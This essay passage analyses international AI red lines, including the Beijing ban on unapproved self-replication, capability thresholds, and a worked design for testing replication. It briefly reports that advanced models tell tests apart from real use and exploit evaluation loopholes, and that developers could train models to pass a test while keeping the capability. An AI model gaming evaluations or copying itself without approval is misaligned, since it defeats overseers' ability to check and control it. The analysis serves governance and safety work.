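One argument for a common text comes from game theory. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where in New York they would try to meet someone they could not contact. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, and almost all chose noon. The station's only advantage was that each person expected the other to think of it. Economists call such a choice a focal point. Rival governments that find it hard to negotiate limits on AI might still observe the same limits if each expects the other to do so, and a well-known list could supply those limits.

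In an example with invented numbers, two governments each choose between keeping to a limit and racing past it. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff of 3. A government that races gets 2 whatever the other does, and one that keeps to the limit alone gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will keep to the limit with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from doing the same and 2 from racing, so it keeps to the limit only if *p* is above two thirds. A joint statement that raises *p* from 50% to 70% would therefore change its decision from racing to keeping to the limit, even though the payoffs stay the same.

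Now suppose that racing past a rival who holds back is worth 4. Racing is then better at every value of *p*, and no joint statement changes that. The focal-point argument therefore works only if governments think a lead in dangerous AI is worth less than a limit that both sides keep. Bengio and the other founders have reason to think so, because a system that escapes human control would harm its owner too. Many officials may disagree. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complains that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates many policy discussions in Washington.

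For *p* to rise, each side must also know that the other has seen the text. The Center for AI Safety wanted its 2023 statement to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. The 22-word statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

But Schelling's idea favours only some kinds of broad text. He thought a limit such as "no gas" could hold in wartime because it is simple, while "some gas" leads to arguments about how much, where and when. The Beijing ban on a system copying itself without human approval is fairly close to "no gas", whereas the ban on "unduly" gaining power is much closer to "some gas".

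### What a signature reveals

Agreement between rivals is also informative, because each side could have refused. It is less informative the more often people sign things they don't believe. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a given scientist takes a danger seriously, and that scientists who do would sign 90% of the time. If those who don't would sign 30% of the time, a signature raises the observer's estimate from 50% to 75%. If they would sign 80% of the time, because the text is vague and refusing is awkward, the estimate rises only to 53%. Selective invitations have the same effect as broad wording, since the people most likely to refuse are not invited.

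China may also be more willing to consider a text that both sides wrote, an advantage that precision cannot replace. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, written before the September 2026 summit in Washington, the former US diplomat Kimmel warns that Beijing may see proposals for a deal on limits as a covert way of containing China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. A carefully measured American standard could therefore fail where a vaguer list that Chinese scientists helped to write would at least be considered.

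### Agreement without shared reasons

People can also accept a rule while disagreeing about why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) quotes Sunstein's example that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. In AI, a researcher who fears human extinction, an official who fears losing control of the internet and a bank's head of security could all support a ban on software that copies itself without permission, and none of them would have to persuade the others first.

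Sunstein's work gives the Beijing method mixed support. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) is mainly about lawyers and judges, who settle a particular case on narrow grounds and leave the big principles alone. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific, while the Beijing drafters did the opposite. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein 2007) is a closer match because it also covers agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which it treats as crucial to making constitutions. But courts usually decide what a constitution's phrases mean in each case, and no court does this for the red lines.

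Stix and Maas had already applied the idea to a different dispute about AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They hoped it would let people who worry about AI's present harms work with people who worry about its long-term dangers. They thought it suited disputes that nobody can settle soon, or that people lack the time to reason through, and both descriptions fit the dialogues.

The missing reasons also matter when somebody wants to change the rule. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model, and asks when its members should raise the cap. The members can't judge that the danger has passed unless they agree on what it was. A government that signed to prevent a loss of control might want to raise the cap once researchers could reliably control AI systems, while one that signed to prevent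 mass unemployment would see no reason to. The same problem would arise if a company asked for an exception to a red line.

### A list with room for more

The Beijing signatories meant their list to grow, and governments have succeeded with this approach before. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to cooperate in protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two and a half years later. If the negotiators had insisted on limits in 1985, they might have had no convention to build on.

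More time than that has passed since the Beijing meeting, and nothing has been added to the list. The ozone negotiators had advantages that the scientists lack, since they spoke for governments, and researchers reported the hole over Antarctica two months after the Vienna meeting. Still, the slow progress is a reason to doubt that broad texts gain detail unless someone has the job of adding it.

### Pugwash and the missile treaty

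The supporters' historical argument rests on the Pugwash conferences, which Gardels also credits with influence on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The historians Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) are more careful. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, they think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. They cite messages of support from heads of state, tributes from Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Nobel Peace Prize that Pugwash shared in 1995. But many relevant records are still classified, and informal talks are hard to trace in the open ones.

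The 1972 treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles is probably the best example of Pugwash influencing policy. The main study is *Unarmed Forces*, a book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, and Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* goes back over its evidence. The argument for limiting defences is that a country that can shoot down its rival's missiles may be more tempted to strike first, and the rival may build more missiles to get through. On Evangelista's account, Soviet scientists came to accept this kind of argument partly through talks with American scientists, and then influenced their own government.

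The last step is the weakest, because Rani finds only weak positive evidence that the scientists changed the Soviet government's position. Rani thinks it just as likely that the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway. On this account, the scientists had good access to officials and made their case when the leaders already had other reasons to want a deal. One commenter objected that a famous success is poor evidence about ordinary dialogues. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much a track two dialogue can achieve at its best, which matters if a few big successes produce most of the benefit.

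According to an ISSF review, American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, and Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism. Scientists who sign AI statements with colleagues from a rival country could face similar accusations.

The history supports holding the meetings more than publishing broad statements. The 1955 appeal by Einstein and Russell was broad, and it did bring the scientists together. But if Pugwash helped to produce the 1972 treaty, it did so through a specific argument about one type of weapon, which participants heard in private and took home. The treaty also came fifteen years after the first conference, and the AI dialogues have existed for only about three years.

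Other differences also weaken the parallel. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss security, whereas Kimmel reports that Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Governments owned the missiles, but companies build most advanced AI. Finke adds that states accepted nuclear inspections because their leaders were very afraid of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war had been at least one in three. It is unclear whether any current leader is that worried about AI.

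One similarity does favour the supporters. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* notes that scientists in the West had little political power compared with popular movements, and Evangelista's account relies on Soviet scientists who could reach their own officials. The Chinese signatories may have similar access today through their government ties.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Governments have also tried the broad approach. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders saw a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made such a statement.

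The two governments had prepared with one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, which went so badly that a long agreement was hardly possible. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Scott Singer, who convenes unofficial US-China talks, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

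The two governments could agree to the sentence because it commits them to so little. It does not mention AI, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the sensors that warn of an attack or the networks that carry orders. Neither government had to describe its systems, let anyone inspect them or define "control". Neither has said that it had been planning to let a machine make the decision, so the sentence may not have changed any plans.

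Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, which prints the two governments' accounts side by side, shows that they still needed some agreement on the wording. In the American account, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and stressed caution about military AI. The Chinese account omits both points but includes the sentence on nuclear weapons. Beijing evidently felt free to leave things out, so its choice to keep that sentence is more informative.

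Readers have since overstated what the sentence commits the two countries to. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the same collection as Xiao, describes it as a principle that nuclear weapons are always under human control, and as "a clear red line" on the military use of AI. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) says that the two countries agreed to limit the integration of AI into nuclear control systems, but they agreed to no such limit. An AI system could detect an attack, choose the targets and recommend a response, and a president who followed its advice would still be making the decision.

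Experts in both countries now want to fill these gaps. Sun would extend the principle to Britain, France and Russia, and examine each step of deploying and using nuclear weapons to find where AI adds risk. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would need red lines within those systems.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports two more proposals. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could use identical words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. The Lima sentence does not cover such attacks. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International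 Peace Research Institute, also cited by AsiaOne, sees the Lima sentence as an important point of agreement, even though both countries show signs of putting more AI into nuclear and related systems.

All these experts treat the sentence as something to build on, as supporters of broad texts would predict. Governments were slower to do so. According to Concordia AI, the two countries did not formally discuss AI risks again before they agreed in May 2026 to restart talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line for communicating about AI emergencies.

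### Whether the words cost anything

The main objection to a broad text is that it hides disagreement and requires nothing of the signatories. Kimmel thinks an agreement carries "little weight" if the countries define its terms differently. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which could mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports a harsher criticism, that Beijing will use talks as a "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. The contributor concedes this may be true but cites the Lima sentence as a sign that limited agreement is possible.

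Supporters can reply that broad agreement should not wait for definitions, because they take too long to settle. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019 and produced three reports on terminology. Jiang and Sisson both took part in those talks, and Jiang still sees a need to define human control. If Biden and Xi had waited for that definition, they could not have announced their agreement in Lima.

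Precision does not guarantee a better result either. In 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies an advantage. That commitment is far more specific than anything in the Beijing list, yet Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither country trusted the other to judge intent.

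These replies show that a broad text can be worth having, but not that the signatories of any particular text agree. Hidden disagreement is most dangerous in a crisis, when one government relies on a shared phrase and discovers that the other meant something else by it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the official talks as an arms control negotiation, and mentions a crisis-management mechanism between the two governments as an alternative. Shared wording would be useful for that even if it weren't binding, but only if both sides understood it the same way.

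### Real agreement and polite agreement

One way to check for agreement is to compare what each side writes when it has no need to please the other. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in more than 40 AI policy and company documents from the US and China. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a more specific overlap. A Chinese framework sets apart advanced systems trained with around 10²⁶ calculations, and a draft US bill aims for a comparable threshold. Such overlap is better evidence of agreement than signatures on a joint statement, but it has limits. Regulators may have copied the number from each other, and it is easier to agree on which systems to examine than on what those systems must never do.

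A survey of American and Chinese experts would show how much support the red lines have. Kimmel took a small step towards one by asking seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety to rate twelve topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly everything. The 13 respondents came from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts in general think, and the poll was not designed to compare Chinese and American opinion.

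A better survey would question experts separately and anonymously, in their own languages, and would include people who have never been invited to the dialogues. It would describe specific cases, such as a coding agent that trained its own successor overnight, and ask whether the system had crossed a line. Suppose that two American experts give the same answer in 80% of cases, and so do two Chinese experts, but an American and a Chinese expert agree in only 50%. That would mean the two countries interpret the joint text differently. If all three figures were near 50%, the rate expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, the wording would be unclear to everybody, and the disagreement would have little to do with rivalry between the countries.

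The survey should also ask what experts would give up for a red line. An expert who supports one might oppose it if it delayed their own country's best model by six months. Some experts, especially those who work closely with a government, will not answer such questions frankly. Researchers can partly get around this by giving half the experts four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and asking only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% of the experts agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has revealed their own answer. But if individual answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, 100 experts in each half would give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

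## The view that a red line must be measurable

A survey could show whether experts read a red line in the same way, but not whether a particular system had crossed it. That requires operationalising the line, which means turning its broad phrase into a test with a stated pass mark. Some people think this should be done before anyone signs. They argue that an untestable line doesn't restrain developers, because a developer that crosses it can always choose a reading under which it did not. The strict and lenient readers of the coding agent's log agreed on every fact and still reached opposite verdicts. A regulator could hardly fine the company on that basis, and a rival government could not tell whether the other side was keeping its word.

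A developer that cares about its reputation may stay well clear of a vague red line because it doesn't know exactly where the line is. But the developers that most need restraining are the least likely to do so.

The scientists who signed the broad texts accept much of this argument. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) statement from Beijing calls for tests of the lines before there is a real risk of a system crossing them, and suggests quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as other ways for developers to show compliance. The IDAIS statement from Venice calls for research that would let states check developers' test results and, later, one another's claims. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the September 2025 appeal to governments, also asks for "clear and verifiable" lines.

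The disagreement is therefore mostly about when to write the tests. Supporters of early agreement would sign first and write them later, but their critics doubt that the tests will follow. The dialogues so far give the critics some support, since none of the statements after Beijing contains a test for any of the five lines.

### What AI researchers think

AI researchers would have to work under these limits, and their opinions are mixed. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research, the subject of half of the first Beijing line. They invited 182 people, and found seven of the participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven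 participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other firms or non-profits.

The 40- to 60-minute interviews included a question about red lines and an optional one about a treaty that would ban AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. Twenty of the 25 participants counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good response. Almost everyone favoured more transparency, for example through mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and five people clearly preferred that to fixed thresholds.

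Participants' expectations about AI progress differed most by employer. Company researchers mostly expected steady improvements to lead to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive. On red lines, Field and colleagues quote two current company researchers, three former ones and two people from non-profits, but no academics. The objections therefore come from people who know the work well, some of whom have a stake in its continuing.

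The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how common those arguments are. Only one in seven invitees took part, the sample was not random, and a single researcher grouped the answers into themes. An AI model, Claude, sorted the participants into the positions in the charts. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should "trigger a big response" from developers or governments, which is closer to a capability threshold than to a ban.

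Participants raised three obstacles, whether or not they supported red lines. The first was timing, because a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would do nothing. The second was enforcement. One company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. The third, the specification problem, is the most serious for anyone who wants measurable lines, because measurement causes it.

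Participant 24, a forecasting researcher at a non-profit, said that the more concrete a red line gets, the "more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, faster each time, until they no longer need people. Suppose regulators forbid any model that scores above 80% on a test of machine-learning engineering. They would ban a model that scores 85% but cannot tell a promising research question from a dull one, so people still direct all its work. They would permit a more dangerous model that scores 70% but is so cheap to run that a company uses a million copies and doubles its pace of research.

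The Beijing wording avoids this problem because it names what people fear, a system that improves itself without human approval, but this also makes the line hard to measure. A speed limit has the same defect as the 80% rule, since people can drive dangerously below it and safely above it, yet it works fairly well because police can enforce it. But a speed limit can be wrong about thousands of drivers a day and still save lives overall, whereas a single failure of a red line against losing control of AI might outweigh all its successes.

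### Capability thresholds and early warnings

Most attempts at measurement have come from companies, several of which promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes such policies as industry-led attempts to define capability levels that trigger mandatory steps, such as pausing a release.

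Some of the thresholds are barely more precise than the Beijing lines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Meta framework that put a model in the "critical" category if it would "uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". Meta itself had to judge whether a determined group could have managed without the model. Meta promised to stop developing such a model if it could not mitigate the risk. The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still starts from outcomes and covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control.

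xAI chose numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI's 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie. Anyone with the questions can check these limits, but a model could lie 49% of the time on MASK and still comply. The number is exact and its connection to losing control of AI is thin, as Participant 24 would have predicted. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, sorts model behaviours into potential for abuse, worrying propensities such as deceiving users, and capabilities that can serve both good and harmful ends.

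A measurable red line can be tied more closely to the danger by basing it on a risk threshold, a statement of how much risk is acceptable. Companies can compare their risk estimates with this threshold directly, as other industries do, or use it to set their capability thresholds, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes. A company that bases its capability thresholds on risk has to explain why a given score corresponds to a given danger, and it can change the threshold if the explanation no longer holds. But nobody has good estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

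Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI pair red lines with early-warning thresholds, which they call yellow lines. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed both kinds of line in July 2024, according to Concordia AI, two months before the scientists in Venice adopted early-warning thresholds. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes a scheme that works much like the Venice one.

The latest version of the framework, 2.0, came out in July 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document for models whose weights anyone can download. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes in five areas: cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The two kinds of line divide models into three zones. Developers can release green models with standard precautions. Yellow models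 need stronger safeguards and authorisation, and red models call for restrictions on development or deployment.

Pairing red lines with yellow lines lets testers report more than whether a model has crossed a red line. In the July 2025 tests for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, no model reached a red line, and none reached a yellow line for cyberattacks.

Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement, co-wrote the November 2026 companion document. The document's rule for the red zone is "Release is suspended or postponed whenever a model crosses domain-specific red lines", and the suspension lasts until the developer has evaluated the model again. Crossing a red line in this framework therefore obliges the developer to act, as crossing a capability threshold does, whereas the Beijing signatories used the term for something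 no system should ever be able to do. The document is guidance for developers in general, not a pledge by Z.AI about its own models, but the company did something similar in August 2026. It let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Even this framework relies on judgement. Tse and colleagues consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. They recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four rather than a separate test for each. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that does not. They also set lower thresholds for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards. These adjustments keep the thresholds close to the real danger,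 but they make it harder for an outsider to check whether a model has crossed one.

### Lines on behaviour

Stuart Russell, one of the founders of the dialogues, prefers to start from what systems do. As Gu (2025) reported in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, Russell told journalists in Hong Kong that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to easily write down what being safe means, but that people can list some things they definitely don't want it to do.

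In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and eight co-authors want each behavioural red line to be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same in every place and time. The last property is hard to reconcile with the Chinese framework, in which the threshold depends on how resilient a society is. The article's red line on replication is that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Unlike the Beijing line, it permits a model that could copy itself but never does.

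Behavioural lines are easier to state, but proving compliance in advance is harder. A tester can show that a system has an ability by finding one success, but a developer who promises that a system will never copy itself has to cover every situation it might meet. Russell and his co-authors accept this burden and want developers to give high-confidence guarantees, like those in aviation and nuclear energy, ideally through formal mathematical proof. They also think a useful line should be difficult to comply with, so that a simple filter on the system's output is not enough. Nobody can yet provide formal proofs of compliance for today's AI models, and the lines are partly a way of pushing developers towards systems where they are possible.

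They admit that some of their examples fail their own criteria. One of their red lines forbids AI systems from advising on weapons of mass destruction, but whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends.

### Ten attempts at copying

Testers have to decide a lot before they can measure whether a model has crossed the replication line. The updated edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes self-replication as a model deploying "a complete, functional replica onto other machines without human supervision". That is clearer than the Beijing wording, but a test needs more detail. The following choices and results are invented.

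| What the testers fix | Their choice |
|---|---|
| System | The model, plus the software that lets it run programs |
| Setting | An isolated network with two machines, each powerful enough to run the model |
| Help allowed | An order to copy itself to the other machine, but no password for it and no further messages |
| Success | Within 24 hours, a copy on the other machine answers 100 questions as well as the original |
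| Trials | Ten, each on a fresh network |

The testers order the model to copy itself because the Beijing line is about ability, which they cannot measure if the model never tries. To test a line about behaviour, they would give the model ordinary work without the order and count any copies it made.

If the model succeeds in 3 of the 10 trials, it has crossed a line that forbids any success but not one that forbids a success rate of 50% or more. Whether it has crossed the red line therefore depends on a threshold that the Beijing signatories never chose. The "any success" version seems closer to what they meant, because one working copy outside human control is dangerous however many attempts failed before it.

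Ten trials are also too few for the company to be confident that its model is below the 50% line. A system with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such tests.

Now suppose the model fails all ten trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about 26% of the time. It could still be able to copy itself in one of every four attempts, and ruling out lower rates takes many more trials.

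| Trials, all of them failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

More trials also make a model more likely to cross an "any success" line. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of crossing it in ten trials and a 63% chance in a hundred. A developer that can choose the number of trials has a good reason to run few, so the rule has to set that number.

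The amount of help the model gets during the test matters just as much. The same model might succeed nine times in ten if it had the password. Testers could make success with the password the early-warning threshold and success without it the red line. In the earlier software company example, the test with the password would have been more realistic, because the manager had given the agent an account on the company's machines.

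This test is fairly precise, but it misses a lot. A model that fails it might still persuade an employee to make the copy, and if a model passes, an administrator might delete its copy within a minute. The test also doesn't cover the other half of the Beijing line, on systems that improve themselves. The hard part there is defining "human approval", and according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. One safeguard the paper proposes is for developers to understand thoroughly the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, which is a sensible duty but not one that anybody could score numerically.

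### Ageing, gaming and lost signatures

Precise lines go out of date. Participant 4, a company researcher, expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and thought that a ban on automating AI research might block progress that turned out to be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, acknowledges part of the problem in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which explains that companies have to prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) raises the related objection that people who forbid specific outputs can never finish the list, because they add each new line only after the harm has appeared. It proposes drawing lines around the patterns of reasoning that lead to harmful outputs, although these are harder to observe than the outputs.

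Supporters of measurable lines can reply that the prohibition and its test don't have to be in the same document. Governments could leave the ban on unapproved copying unchanged for decades and let a technical body replace the test every year. The Montreal Protocol works somewhat like this, since its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest a model after any material change to its training, tools or architecture, so that nobody relies on results from an earlier version.

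Developers may also train their models to pass the test. A company could teach its model to fail at copying itself between the two machines in the example but leave it able to copy itself elsewhere. Test results may mislead even if no developer intends it, since Tse and colleagues report that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

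Testers can make this harder by varying the test, keeping its details secret and retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. Tse and colleagues recommend retraining because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case. But if a test is secret, a rival government cannot check the result, and being able to check was the main reason for wanting a measurable line. Two governments could run the tests together, but they would have to show each other their best models, or at least let a neutral body examine them. The Venice signatories thought testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and doubted that it would ever be enough on its own, so they also wanted safety cases.

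The last objection is that precise lines lose signatories, because a group that needs unanimity agrees less easily on a specific clause than on a broad one. At the Athens workshop organised by The Future Society, 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from leading AI companies and national safety institutes, treated political feasibility as a requirement for an enforceable line.

If a company signs "no self-replication" but rejects "no successes in 299 trials", others learn something useful from its refusal that its signature on the broad text would have hidden. That information does little to make up for the missing agreement if the company has the most capable model, or if the objector is one of the two governments whose agreement matters most.

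A compromise is for everyone to sign the broad line and agree at the same time on who will write the test and by when. That would keep the signatures and assign a job the dialogues have so far left undone. But whoever chose between "any success" and "50%" would decide what the red line forbids.

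## The view that invited scientists should not draw the lines

Some critics think a few dozen invited scientists are the wrong people to decide what a red line forbids. Some doubt that the signatories speak for AI researchers in general. Others think that how much risk to accept isn't a scientific question, and others distrust unanimous expert statements on any subject.

### Who gets invited

Some eminent researchers reject the premise these scientists share. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, as earlier technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it. They also warned that drastic policies meant to stop superintelligence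 could make things worse.

A critic who shares these doubts can say that the Beijing signatures are almost no evidence of what the field thinks. Suppose there are 5,000 senior AI researchers. If only 5% of them feared a catastrophe, the organisers would still have 250 people to choose from for 24 places, and the statement would look the same as if 95% did.

The organisers can partly answer this objection with a survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas are also the least concerned about catastrophe. If learning the arguments makes people worry, then organisers who invite worried scientists are also inviting the better informed ones.

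But the causation could run the other way, since researchers who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it, just as astronomers usually know less astrology than astrologers do. A better test would be to present the main arguments to a random half of a group of sceptical researchers and compare the two halves' opinions some months later.

Who is invited also matters more for some lines than for others. Someone who considers AI an ordinary technology can still object to software that helps people design nerve agents or shuts down hospitals. The lines on replication, power seeking and deception depend much more on the idea that a system might escape human control, so agreement on those three is the weakest evidence of what the field thinks.

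The Beijing participants also included people not known for worrying about AI, such as the newcomers from Zhipu AI and ByteDance. A more varied group has since supported the general idea of red lines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had more than 100 contributors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, none of which had a current employee on the dialogues' lists up to Shanghai. Its priorities include "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control. This support is not fully independent, because all four founders of the dialogues sit on the 14-member steering committee. It is also support for research into red lines, not for any of the five Beijing red lines.

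### Whose decision it is

Scientists can estimate how likely a disaster is, but the estimate does not determine whether to accept the risk. Suppose they agree that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people, which is 100 deaths on average, and that the model would help doctors save 1,000 lives. A government that compares averages would allow the release, while one that refuses any avoidable chance of a disaster on that scale would forbid it. Neither has made a scientific mistake, and no experiment could settle their disagreement.

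People who make this objection therefore ask who gets to choose. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, contrasts rules "shaped behind closed doors" with rules that rest on open, international science. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, was writing about a G7 summit where heads of state met technology executives, not about the scientists' dialogues. But the dialogues also meet in private, and the lists from Oxford to Shanghai include nobody whose main post is in Africa, Latin America, India or Japan. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji have documented how international AI governance more generally sidelines the priorities of poorer countries.

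Supporters of early agreement can reply that the scientists only sign a recommendation, which governments are free to ignore, and that anyone may write a different one. They cannot rely on this reply too heavily, though, because they value a well-known list as something rival governments might converge on. If the list has that effect, the scientists who wrote it have influenced the outcome, and countries that join later will find it harder to change.

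Governments don't always include more people either. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich countries. No country from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

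### What twenty other jurisdictions forbid

Reading the absent countries' rules is one way to find out what they want. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 20 "AI middle powers", which it defines as places that host no developer of the most advanced models but still influence how people use and regulate them. The sample includes the European Union, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

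Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, using the same search terms everywhere. AI tools helped them extract much of the text, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. If a completed search turned up no rule, the researchers recorded that as a finding. They collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, which contain 382 provisions on risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions or serious incident reporting.

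Of these provisions, 127 forbid something: 90 a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. In the Beijing list, by contrast, three of the five lines forbid a capability. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold, and 56% do not mention any way of detecting a breach. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these rules do not match the international debate about red lines, which is largely about capabilities.

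The rules also cover mostly different subjects from the Beijing text. The researchers compared the rules with the areas named by the Global Call for AI Red Lines and found one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none concerning offensive cyber capabilities. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. The EU's bans on scraping facial images and on inferring people's political opinions from their bodies are binding law, but the Beijing text contains nothing like them.

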